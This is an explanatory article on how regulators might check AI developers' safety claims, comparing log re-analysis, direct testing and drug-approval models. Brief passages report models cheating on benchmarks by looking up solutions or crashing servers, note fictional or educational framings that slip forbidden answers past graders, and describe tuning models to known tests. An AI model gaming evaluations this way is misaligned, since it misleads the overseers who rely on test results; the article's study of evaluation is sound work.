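# Regulator access to AI models for independent evaluation

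## What a regulator can do with a developer's safety claim

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test those models before release and publish some of the results, usually in a document called a system card. Governments want to know whether the results are true. A regulator can take the company's word, or it can seek access to the company's records, the model, or both. Two government bodies already test models: in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that their tests before release have found safety problems that developers then fixed. How much access a regulator needs depends on what it is trying to find out.

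Suppose a developer reports that its model gave forbidden answers to 20 of 1,000 test prompts (2%). A forbidden answer is one the developer's own rules prohibit, such as working instructions for a bomb. A regulator can read the report, re-analyse the logged answers, rerun the same prompts, run new prompts the developer has never seen, and keep querying the model after release.

The developer's test is an evaluation because it measures something about the model. An audit checks a claim or a duty, such as whether the 2% figure is accurate or whether the developer ran the tests that a law requires. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction. A regulator that runs 1,000 of its own prompts through the model is evaluating it, and the work becomes an audit when the regulator compares the result with what the developer claimed or was required to do.

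### Reading the report

A violation rate like 2% depends on the standard, prompts and grader used to measure it, and changing any of these could produce a different rate for the same model. The safety benchmark *AILuminate* (2025), from the industry consortium MLCommons, has a written standard for what counts as a violation, a set of prompts, an automated grader made of several language models, and a method for turning the counts into a grade. Humans rate a small share of the answers to check the grader.

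A careful reader can notice that the developer did not report one of these choices, or that it tested the model only with its safety filters on. Omissions are common, and CAISI complains that evaluators often do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid.

The reader can also estimate how much chance might have affected the 2% figure. The standard error measures how far the rate would typically move if the developer had drawn a different 1,000 prompts from the same pool. It is √(p(1−p)/n), where *p* is the reported rate and *n* is the number of prompts. Here it is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of about 0.9 points, or a range of 1.1% to 2.9%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error beside every score.

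That formula assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 1,000 prompts are 100 requests in ten wordings each, they carry less information than 1,000 independent prompts would. Miller recomputed the standard error for three real tests with related questions and found that the correct values were 1.1, 1.9 and 3 times the naive ones. If the standard error tripled, the margin on the developer's claim would be 2.6 percentage points, which is more than the rate itself.

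### Re-analysing the logged answers

None of this helps if the developer counted wrongly. The regulator needs the test logs (the stored prompts, answers and grades) to check the count.

Automated graders make many mistakes, and these matter most when forbidden answers are rare. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) compared a grader with trained human annotators on 1,250 answers, each judged in four categories of harm, for a total of 5,000 decisions. The humans found harm in 146 of these, or 2.9%. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-5 working from a written rubric, missed 76 of those and flagged 233 that the humans had passed. It flagged 303 in total, or 6.1%, so a developer relying on it would have reported about twice the rate of harm that the humans found.

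Grading errors can also make a model look safer than it is. If a grader missed half of all forbidden answers and raised no false alarms, a model that gave forbidden answers 4% of the time would be scored at 2%. Of the 76 misses in the study, 63 involved harmful content in an educational, medical, fictional or similar frame, and people commonly use such frames to get forbidden answers from a model.

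*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured the same problem using 36 demonstration prompts from AILuminate, four models and three automated judges. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the result, and disagreement between judges over particular answers accounted for another 17%. In this test and a second one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. With the same correction, the developer's margin of 0.9 points would grow to between 1.8 and 2.9. The sample was small and other tests will differ, but 0.9 is best treated as a minimum.

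Logs can also show that some responses were error messages rather than answers. If the grader had passed 300 error messages among the 1,000 responses as safe, the true rate would be 20 in 700, or 2.9%. The case study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports similar faults, including failures in the model's use of its tools.

CAISI has also found an unexpected problem in its own evaluations. Writing for the centre in late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described a search of its old logs for models that had cheated, for example by looking up solutions on the internet or by crashing a server instead of exploiting the flaw under test. On one internal cybersecurity benchmark, models had succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs. These evaluations tested skill rather than refusal, but CAISI had run them itself and still needed the transcripts to find the cheating.

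A regulator that has the logs can catch a developer that left unfavorable answers out of the count or graded them leniently. But the regulator still relies on the developer to provide genuine and complete logs.

### Rerunning the same prompts

To rerun the test, the regulator needs access to the model. It usually gets this access through an API (application programming interface), which lets outsiders send inputs to a model and receive its outputs without having a copy of it. The regulator sends the 1,000 prompts and grades the answers.

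Rerunning a developer's test can expose invented logs, or a test that the developer ran on a different version of the model or under undisclosed settings. It can also expose a developer that ran the test many times and published only the best result. Suppose the true rate is 2.8% and the developer runs the test ten times. If the runs vary as much as the standard error predicts, the lowest of the ten results will be about 2.0% on average, even though all the logs behind it are authentic.

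A rerun will rarely reproduce the number exactly, because models choose their words partly at random, so a result of 2.6% would be no cause for alarm. According to the paper introducing the statistics library *evalci* (2026), two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Scores can vary even with the randomness switched off. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which the computing infrastructure alone changed accuracy scores, with standard deviations of up to nine points.

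A major weakness of rerunning the developer's test is that the developer already knows the prompts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer with information about a test can change how the model responds to the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Such a model would pass the same 1,000 prompts every time a regulator reran them.

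### Running new, secret prompts

A regulator can check a developer's safety claim with a held-out test set, meaning questions or data that the evaluator keeps from the developer so that nobody can have trained or tuned the model on them. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency that houses CAISI, distinguishes two quantities that a single score tends to blur: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Rerunning old prompts measures benchmark accuracy, but the public has more reason to care about generalized accuracy.

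NIST has also set up a programme of this kind, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data that the agency keeps private. The initial tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and video, rather than whether models give forbidden answers, and NIST cautions that results should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks.

Now suppose the regulator writes 1,000 fresh prompts and finds forbidden answers to 3.5% of them. The standard error of that figure is 0.58 points. For the difference between two independent rates, Miller gives the standard error as the square root of the sum of the two squared errors:

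√(0.44² + 0.58²) ≈ 0.73 points

The gap of 1.5 points is therefore about 2.05 standard errors, just above the conventional threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. If the two true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in 25.

That is weak evidence, because even the smallest correction for related questions in Miller's three tests (1.1 times) would bring the gap back within the range of chance. With 1,000 prompts on each side, a regulator would also miss a real gap of 1.5 points nearly half the time. To cut that risk to one in five, the regulator would need about 3,700 fresh prompts to compare with the developer's 1,000.

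Even a gap between the developer's score and the regulator's that was certainly real would not show that the developer was dishonest. The regulator's prompts may be harder, or its grader may be stricter. The developer may have found failures on its own prompts and fixed them in good faith, which improves the score on those prompts more than on others. The developer's prompts may also have leaked into the training data accidentally.

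The regulator can resolve some of this by testing. It can rerun the old prompts alongside the new ones with a single grader. If the old ones now also give 3.5%, the cause lies in the grading, the settings or the version of the model. If they still give 2%, the regulator can run both sets on another company's model that has seen neither. If that model also does worse on the new prompts, they are probably harder. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that tests of a model's outputs cannot show what the developer knew or meant, so the regulator would have to go back to the company's records for that.

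### Querying the model after release

A test describes the model only on the day it is run, and developers keep changing their models, and the software around them, after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want automated monitoring of how a model behaves through its API. NIST also sees a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world use. A regulator that repeats its tests can catch a safety filter that the developer has loosened since approval, or an update that accidentally weakened the model's refusals.

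A regulator that tests a model every month and reacts whenever a result falls outside the 95% range has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year, even if the model never changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one safeguard, a null test. The evaluator compares two samples of answers from the same model to measure how much apparent change the method produces when there is no real change.

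### Levels of access

Rerunning prompts, writing new ones and monitoring require only black-box access, in which the regulator sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's internal information, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its activations (the values it computes while running) and the ability to train it further. Casper and colleagues class access to documents, data and logs separately, as outside-the-box access. Re-analysis depends only on these materials, so without them a regulator with a complete copy of the weights could still be unable to check the developer's count.

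The boundaries between access levels are not settled. Brundage and colleagues count seeing the model's written reasoning as grey-box access, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows it under black-box access. That paper also treats time as a separate dimension, with good reason, since AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

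With white-box access, a regulator can test whether the model could give a forbidden answer, while the 2% only measures how often it does. An evaluator can train the model further to see whether the knowledge behind a refusal is still there, or use the model's internals to search for prompts that get past its refusals. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access will not always be enough, but they regard it as the indispensable minimum because it gives evidence about the actual model on offer, whereas the same training data or procedure can produce many models that behave differently.

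### Four positions

People disagree about which of these things a regulator should do. Some want it to demand the developer's full evidence and re-analyse it, as drug regulators do with clinical trials. Others want it to test the model directly, with a legal power like the one the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission. A third group, which includes Brundage and colleagues, would rely on independent evaluators, so that the public doesn't have to depend on companies assessing themselves or on governments having all the necessary expertise. Others would keep access voluntary and let developers decide who gets access and how much, because outside access can leak trade secrets and takes up staff time.

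## Reviewing the developer's submission, as drug regulators do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs companies may sell, almost entirely on evidence the companies produce. Its drug centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself", apart from limited research, according to FDA's *Development & Approval Process*. The company runs and pays for the trials, and a team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists at the agency reviews the data. An "FDA for AI" on this pattern would audit very large sets of records and do little testing of models, and it would have the power to keep a product off the market.

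### How a drug gets through review

A company that wants to try a new drug on people first files an investigational new drug application with its laboratory and animal results and its plan for the first human trials. FDA has 30 days to review it, according to Biotility, a University of Florida training programme. FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities* says that reviewers ask whether the drug is reasonably safe to study in humans and whether the proposed studies will provide the data needed to judge it. If they are not satisfied, the agency can impose a clinical hold, which bars the company from going ahead. FDA says senior managers at its drug centre review every hold to keep the decisions consistent.

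Each trial follows a protocol, which states who may take part, what dose they get, which outcome will count as success and how the company will analyse the results. The company has to write the protocol before the results exist, because otherwise it could measure ten outcomes and report only the best one. A useless drug with a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of ten independent outcomes has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one.

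The company then runs trials, first for basic toxicity, often in healthy volunteers, and later for safety and benefit in patients. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether this system could work for AI. Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist who wrote a history of FDA's drug regulation. They point out that the regulator follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, though with less precision. Every drug under study in the United States needs the agency's permission, so a company would struggle to run a trial there without FDA knowing.

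When the company applies to sell the drug, it submits the animal and human test data, its own analyses and a description of how it makes the product. The human data are recorded for each patient in standard electronic tables of doses, laboratory results, scans and side effects. An agency statistician can use these tables to re-analyse the trial, for example by recomputing the main result, using a different method to count patients who dropped out, or checking whether the drug helped men but harmed women.

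Re-analyzing the data cannot show whether the patients were real, so FDA also sends inspectors to some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trial to compare the submitted data with the original medical records. After its review, the agency either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter", which rejects the application in its present form. All drugs have side effects, and FDA uses "safe" to mean that the benefits appear to outweigh the known risks.

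FDA has less power over a company after approving its drug. It can still require further trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market. But Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg of the new drugs that FDA approved in 2008. The companies had made 85 commitments to carry out further studies of these drugs. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 (31%) and submitted another eight for review.

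Under this procedure, the developer that reported forbidden answers to 20 of 1,000 prompts would file its prompts, grading rules, model version and pass mark before the test, and the regulator could object to any of them. After the test, the developer would hand over all 1,000 answers with their grades, along with the logs of any other runs. The regulator's staff would regrade the answers and recount the forbidden ones. An inspector might visit to compare the submitted logs with those on the developer's servers. None of this would require the regulator to prompt the model.

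### Europe's late start on raw data

A regulator can run a respected approval system without routinely re-analysing patient data. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates many of the EU's medicines, normally receives trial results as aggregated summaries or as PDF listings of individual patient data. According to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, these formats can hinder analysis and slow the evaluation. To analyse a PDF listing, a statistician would first have to convert it back into a usable dataset.

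EU law already lets regulators ask for the underlying data. In July 2022 EMA launched a pilot in which companies voluntarily submit this data electronically as part of an application. Participants sign terms that allow the agency to re-analyse the data, run additional analyses and produce visualisations (EMA, 2025). The agency shares the results so that the company can replicate them, which could also reveal the agency's mistakes.

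Five applications had entered the pilot by December 2023, when EMA surveyed the people involved. The interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, found that 83% of respondents saw some added value for assessing medicines and 93% saw added value for choosing which trial sites to inspect. One benefit they named for assessment was that regulators could answer some of their own questions from the data rather than sending them to the company. The respondents thought that statistical analysis helped most with complex applications and with drugs whose balance of benefit and risk was contentious. The report therefore suggests simple summaries for every application and deeper analysis for selected ones.

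These are participants' opinions on five applications, and they do not show how often the data changed a decision. The pilot also found that regulators across Europe needed more people skilled in statistical programming, biostatistics and modelling how drugs move through the body. An AI regulator that demanded developers' logs would need people with equivalent skills for AI, and it would have to compete with developers to hire them.

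Growth has been slow. The pilot had selected thirteen applications by December 2025, according to EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026). A parallel project on animal data had received standardised datasets with 27 applications, and regulators had analysed 15 of them. Even so, the HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group's *NDSG workplan 2026-2028* (2026) schedules a move to systematic submission of patient data for centrally authorised medicines between 2026 and 2028, in line with the EU's revised pharmaceutical law. The follow-up report on the pilot is due in the second quarter of 2027, after that move has begun.

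### What re-analysis has found

Peer review can miss problems that appear in the raw data, as three cancer drugs show. Researchers at China's National Cancer Center compared the published trial results for each drug with FDA's own analysis and described the differences in *JAMA Oncology*. *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* (Craven, 2025) reports on their article.

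When FDA reviewed olaparib for advanced prostate cancer, its analysis suggested that patients without a variant in the BRCA genes might do worse on the drug. A reader could not have discovered this from the published report. The agency limited its approval to patients who have the variant.

The sotorasib trial was open-label, so doctors and patients knew who was getting which treatment. FDA found that patients had dropped out unevenly between the two groups and that the trial's own doctors had read scans in ways that favoured the drug. The company had also triggered re-readings of scans that altered the interim results. Of these problems, only the early dropout had appeared in the published studies. FDA left the drug's accelerated approval in place.

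The third treatment, ciltacabtagene autoleucel, uses a patient's own modified immune cells. FDA's data showed more fatal adverse events in the first 90 days and a trend towards worse survival in the first ten months, neither of which the published papers had made clear.

This is good evidence that re-analysis can matter, but poor evidence of how often it does. The article is an opinion piece about three drugs, all of which had gone before FDA's outside cancer advisers. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School told Craven that the agency had held advisory meetings for 5% to 10% of new drug approvals. If FDA calls such meetings mainly for difficult applications, the three drugs are probably worse than average. Craven reports a change in the approval only for olaparib. The article also compares FDA's analysis with the published papers, and FDA found the problems in data the companies had given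 it, so the article does not show that the companies hid anything from the agency.

A system card is the closest AI equivalent to a published drug trial paper, and it can just as easily hide poor results in a subgroup. Suppose 100 of the developer's 1,000 prompts were in Swahili. If the model gave forbidden answers to 11% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall rate would be only 2%. A reviewer with the logs could find this difference in an afternoon, but couldn't detect it from the overall rate alone.

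### What makes a trial worth running

Approval rules also affect which products companies submit. Suppose that a company knows its drug is useless. A trial will still make the drug look effective some of the time, by chance. Let α be the probability of that false approval, *R* the revenue from approval and *c* the cost of the trial. The company gains on average from running the trial whenever

α × *R* > *c*

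If an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of being approved and would bring in $1 billion in revenue, its expected revenue is $50 million. Any trial that costs less than that is profitable on average. With a $30 million trial, the company would lose the $30 million 19 times in 20 but still make an average profit of $20 million.

The economist Aleksey Tetenov turned this into a rule for regulators in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016). To deter companies that know their products are bad, the regulator should set α no higher than *c* divided by *R*. Tetenov estimated that this ratio is around 15% for an average late-stage drug trial. On that estimate, trials are expensive enough that the usual 5% standard is stricter than deterrence requires. But the 5% standard fails to deter companies whose drugs have unusually large markets or unusually cheap trials. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis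 Testing* (2022), by Bates, Jordan, Sklar and Soloff, extended the approach by treating the statistical standard as part of a contract between a regulator and a company that knows more about its product.

The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and the chance that doctors notice that the drug does nothing. It also shows why a regulator might demand two successful trials. If a useless drug has an independent 5% chance of succeeding in each trial, it has a 0.25% chance of succeeding in both. With $1 billion at stake, running the two trials would be worthwhile for the company only if together they cost less than $2.5 million, and few human trials cost that little.

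Many AI tests are cheap to repeat, so a developer could profit from rerunning one until an unsafe model passes. This is an inference from the drug arithmetic and has not been observed in AI companies. Suppose that a safety test costs $10,000 in computing time and that an unsafe model passes 5% of the time by luck. A developer that could keep trying would need 20 attempts on average, costing $200,000. If approval were worth $1 billion, the developer would have a strong financial reason to continue. To deter it by cost alone, the regulator would have to reduce the chance of a lucky pass on each attempt below one in 100,000.

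The inference assumes that the attempts are independent. Repeating the same prompts on the same model would give similar scores each time, so repetition alone would help the developer less than the figures imply. But a developer can change the prompts, the grader or the version of the model between attempts, and submit whichever combination passes.

Cheap tests also help the regulator, because it can ask for larger ones. Suppose a model passes if no more than 3% of its answers are forbidden, and its true rate is 4%. With 1,000 independent prompts, it has about a 6% chance of passing. With 10,000, it has less than one chance in a million. Requiring ten times as many patients might end a drug's development, whereas requiring ten times as many prompts would add a modest computing bill. Larger tests reduce the role of luck, but they don't correct for a developer having tuned the model to the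 test.

The harder problem is that the regulator may never learn about the failed attempts. A drug trial involves hospitals, ethics boards and often hundreds of patients, so other people know it happened, whereas an AI developer can run a safety test overnight on its own machines. Carpenter and Ezell write that drug approval depends, among other conditions, on the regulator being able to observe that testing has taken place. A rule requiring developers to register every test in advance would be easy to write but hard to enforce without access to their systems.

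### The case for an FDA for AI

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a congressional hearing that the United States should create an FDA-like regime for AI, to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. The same year, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop argued for such a regime at greater length in *Safe before sale*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. *Safe before sale* proposed approval gates for foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products. Developers would have to show a regulator that a model was safe before releasing it.

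Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the resulting data to decide whether the company may go further. They describe how these two parts strengthen each other, which gives the proposal more support than an analogy between two dangerous products. A veto would be arbitrary without test data, and a company that faced no veto would have little reason to test as thoroughly as the regulator wants, or in the way it wants. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether approval regulation is the best policy, even for drugs.

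The veto also affects companies that are never refused. A regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would need to convince itself, so companies test more than they otherwise would. Drug companies also have reason to stay on good terms with the agency, because they expect to submit more products to it and their newest products tend to earn the most. AI developers release new models every few months and would presumably feel the same pressure if each one needed approval.

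The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, brought together lawyers, former officials, computer scientists and experts on the FDA to consider the idea. Its memo calls approval before sale potentially the strongest point at which to intervene, because a company then has the most to gain by complying. It also emphasises how much knowledge the FDA's requirements have produced. Much of the drug industry was opaque before the agency existed. Companies then had to study and document how their products worked in order to sell them, and a field of expertise grew up around the results. On this view, requiring AI companies to keep records would be worthwhile even if the regulator never rejected a model.

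Joseph Ross of the Yale School of Medicine made a related point when Craven asked about the three cancer drugs. Companies gave FDA their data to get permission to sell their products, and they did not expect the agency to publish it. For anyone who wants AI developers' raw logs, the most useful lesson from drug regulation is probably that companies hand over detailed records when they need the regulator's permission to sell, and have much less reason to do so when the regulator can only ask.

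AI Now's experts also objected that AI policy deals with harm too narrowly. The FDA considers whether a drug works as well as whether it is safe, since almost any risk is too high for a drug that does nothing. A regulator doing the same for AI would ask a company to show what its product is good for. That is reasonable to ask of software sold to detect tumours, but much harder to apply to a chatbot that people use for homework, legal questions and companionship.

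### Where the fit is poor

The memo concludes that FDA's methods suit AI applications better than the base models they are built on. An application has a purpose, so a regulator can ask how often it fails at that purpose and who gets hurt. For a base model, the regulator would have to identify in advance every harm that any later use might cause, which the memo describes as a potentially intractable problem. It suggests looking instead at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. At a minimum, it recommends that developers document base models and their training data so that others can evaluate what gets built on them.

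Carpenter and Ezell reach a similar judgement by a different method. They set out the conditions that make drug approval workable and check whether frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) meets them.

The regulator needs a stable product to approve. Patients who take a drug all take the same substance, so their results can be pooled. A model's behaviour can change after further training, or when somebody connects it to new tools. The regulator would have to decide which changes require a new approval. The threshold needs to be low enough that the evidence on file still describes the model people use, but high enough that developers don't constantly need new approvals.

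The regulator also needs to know what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, and researchers have spent decades working out how to measure the damage and estimate its probability. Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI has no comparable set of known harms with known frequencies. Developers can invite people to attack a model, but those people will mostly try attacks they have already thought of. Similarly, American regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions before 2008 but did not test for a large enough fall in house prices.

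Carpenter and Ezell regard this mismatch, together with the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and limits on development, as perhaps the greatest obstacle on their list. The mismatch weakens the case for re-analysis in particular. A statistician who re-analyses a trial can find problems that show up in the data, such as the worse outcomes among some olaparib patients. But if a developer never tested whether its model would help someone attack a power grid, the regulator cannot find the answer in the logs, however carefully it reads them. A regulator that reviewed the protocol in advance could insist on the missing test, but only if someone there had thought of it.

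The objection is weaker for harms that people can already specify. Tests can measure whether a model gives out bomb-making instructions, for example, so drug-style review of claims about such harms looks feasible now. A regulator could start with those claims and leave unknown harms to other methods, although its approval would then cover less than the public might suppose.

Review before sale would also come too late to prevent some dangers. A drug that is kept off the market harms few people, but an unreleased model can still cause damage if somebody steals its weights, so a regulator might want a say before training begins. Small developers and foreign ones could escape the system. Carpenter and Ezell think the cost of training may help here because it limits the number of companies involved, and because training requires large data centres that a government can detect. They note that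 cheaper training methods could weaken this advantage.

A regulator would also need staff to review submissions and money to pay them. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, but no comparable workforce exists for AI. The FDA funds much of its reviewing with fees from drug companies. AI Now's memo warns that this gives the industry leverage, because the agency has to account for its budget to the companies whose products it judges.

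Carpenter and Ezell still consider approval regulation possible for AI. The 1906 law that began federal drug regulation let the government inspect products and remove them from the market, but it did not require approval before sale. That requirement came in the 1930s, and the duty to prove that a drug works came in 1962, after scientists had developed better methods and the public had lived through several crises. AI regulation could follow the same path, starting with reporting duties and moving to a veto as tests improve. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the main weakness of this approach, which is that the worst harms might occur before the regulator has finished learning.

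### Drug regulators look for faster and more direct checks

FDA has begun to change the methods that some AI policy experts look to. In April 2026 it announced that AstraZeneca and Amgen were running trials that report results as they happen. AstraZeneca's is a mid-stage trial in mantle cell lymphoma, and Amgen's is an early one in small cell lung cancer. In an ordinary trial, hospitals send data to the company, which analyses them and passes them to the agency, sometimes years later. For these trials, each company agreed with FDA in advance on which signals to report. FDA says it has already received and validated signals from AstraZeneca's trial through an outside firm, Paradigm Health. The agency planned a larger pilot for the summer and eventually wants trials to run continuously, without long gaps between phases.

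FDA gives up some detail for speed. It will monitor high-level signals about safety and benefit but will not collect all the patient-level data, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026). *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that almost 240 organisations commented on the proposed pilot. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group for drug companies, urged the agency to stick to its statement that it did not expect to require patient-level data. The group also asked whether "real-time data" meant raw hospital records, uncleaned trial entries, or datasets that the company had already checked and released.

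That last question matters for AI too. Even if a developer sent its test results to a regulator every night, the regulator would still depend on the developer to decide what to include. Real-time reporting would make it harder to change a result later, because the regulator would have seen the earlier version. Schell wrote in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* in November 2026 that nobody had yet shown that real-time reporting would meaningfully shorten drug development.

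FDA's ideas go further for medical devices built on generative AI, which might summarise a patient's records or suggest a diagnosis. In August 2026 its device centre published a discussion paper on how to assess them. According to the paper, methods designed for ordinary software probably won't be enough, because the same question can produce different answers and the range of possible questions is practically unlimited. It suggests assessing a device in roughly the way a profession assesses a doctor. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes the proposal in detail.

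The device would first face benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge, analytic ability, safety behaviour, communication and performance across different populations. A device that knew a lot of medicine could still fail if it did not recognise an emergency and alert a human. Independent adjudicators might conduct these tests. The next stage, which the agency calls clinical confirmation, would check performance in more realistic conditions. The manufacturer might run the device on old patient records, or use a "shadow deployment", in which the device works alongside clinicians in a hospital. After approval, the device might have to repeat the benchmarks periodically, much as some doctors have to renew their certification.

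The paper suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician in practice, so the device would not have to be perfect to pass. This comparison gives the regulator a standard for how much failure is acceptable, which a 2% rate of forbidden answers does not provide. General-purpose chatbots have no obvious equivalent of the median clinician.

FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The unfulfilled study commitments for drugs approved in 2008 are a reason for caution, because FDA would rely more on evidence gathered after approval, the stage at which it has had least success in getting companies to deliver. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the device centre has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz, who advises device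 companies, also complains that FDA's paper does not explain how a manufacturer should set requirements for a product whose outputs vary, though any pass mark would have to come from those requirements.

The plan resembles direct testing more than traditional drug review, since it involves putting questions to the finished product and grading the answers. But it leaves open who would write the tests, and FDA has not proposed running them in its own laboratories. Lenz describes the benchmarks as reusable tests and datasets, and reusable tests lose value once manufacturers have seen the questions. The plan is also tentative. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and it invited comments until October 19, 2026. FDA began working on rules for earlier kinds of AI device in 2019 and took years to produce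 its main guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Like AI Now's experts, FDA's device centre favours evaluating applications over base models. Covington, a law firm, reports that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model inside it. The foundation model's developer could file information about the model with FDA for device makers to cite in their submissions, but would not have to.

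## Giving the regulator power to test the model itself

The best argument for letting regulators test AI models themselves is that testing a model is faster and safer than repeating a drug trial. FDA has a good reason to rely on drug companies' own trials, because repeating a late-stage trial could take years and cost tens of millions of dollars, and would expose hundreds more patients to a drug that may not work. A regulator that doubts an AI developer's claim can put new questions to the model the same afternoon, and a bad answer to a government tester does little harm.

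Suppose a regulator writes 10,000 new prompts to check the claim that a model gives forbidden answers to 2% of prompts. If the answers average 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the developer charges $25 per million tokens, the answers cost $250 in total. With that many independent prompts, the 95% margin of error on a 2% rate falls from 0.9 percentage points to less than 0.3. Writing the prompts and grading the answers would cost far more than running the prompts, but the regulator could reuse much of that work on the next company's model.

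Direct testing also lets the regulator choose which tests to run. If the developer's logs omit an important test, a regulator with access to the model can run it, rather than only being able to ask the developer for it.

Developers sometimes grant this access voluntarily, but they can refuse it. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to US Senate leaders, co-signed by Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and other organisations. The signatories argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and that audits of AI models must be mandatory and independent. They also wanted the government to set binding safety standards, but did not specify whether the government should run the tests itself.

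### An early proposal for government testing

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued for government testing more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic. Governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and haphazard. They wanted governments to build their own systems for measuring AI's capabilities and effects, much as governments already measure inflation.

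One use of this power would be to check whether AI products on the market comply with the law. Developers keep updating their systems, so a product that met a legal standard at launch might later breach it, and the government would need to keep testing.

Whittlestone and Clark's main example was *Gender Shades*, a 2018 project in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face analysis systems worked less consistently for some genders and skin types than for others. IBM responded by updating its system. But the project was a one-off, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to make such audits continuous.

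Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should do much of this work in-house. Officials who ran tests would come to understand the technology and could advise colleagues who were writing the rules. The government could also reuse its tools and would depend less on outside firms. They were happy for the government to contract out some of the work, as long as it set the objectives and kept the core datasets.

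Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test commercially available AI systems, with no more information than an ordinary customer could expect to get. With that access, a regulator could run new prompts through a chatbot already on sale, but could not test an unreleased model, switch off the safety filters or examine the weights. They also expected that governments would not usually be the ones to assess compliance with the AI law that the EU was then drafting. The EU has since given its regulator much more power than they suggested.

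### How NIST tests face recognition software

NIST has tested face recognition software for more than two decades, and its method is the closest working precedent for government testing of AI models. A developer packages its software to fit NIST's programming interface and sends the agency a compiled copy. NIST can run this copy without seeing how it works, which protects the developer's trade secrets. Developers anywhere in the world can participate for free.

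NIST then runs the software on its own computers, using photographs that the developer has never seen. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) describes tests in which the main collection held 26.6 million police mugshots and similar portraits of 12.3 million people.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) sets out several of NIST's rules to stop developers from gaming the test. NIST first runs the software on a few sample images to confirm that it produces the same output as the developer's own copy. The software must not learn from the test photographs or try to contact a server. If NIST catches it trying, the agency stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. NIST usually lets a developer submit new software only once every four months, partly to limit how fast the developer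 can tune its product to the hidden photographs.

NIST's results are useful to buyers because the accuracy of face recognition software varies widely between developers. In one kind of test, the software searches a gallery of 12 million people for the person in a new photograph. In one scenario, it failed to find the right person in anywhere from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50% of searches, depending on the developer.

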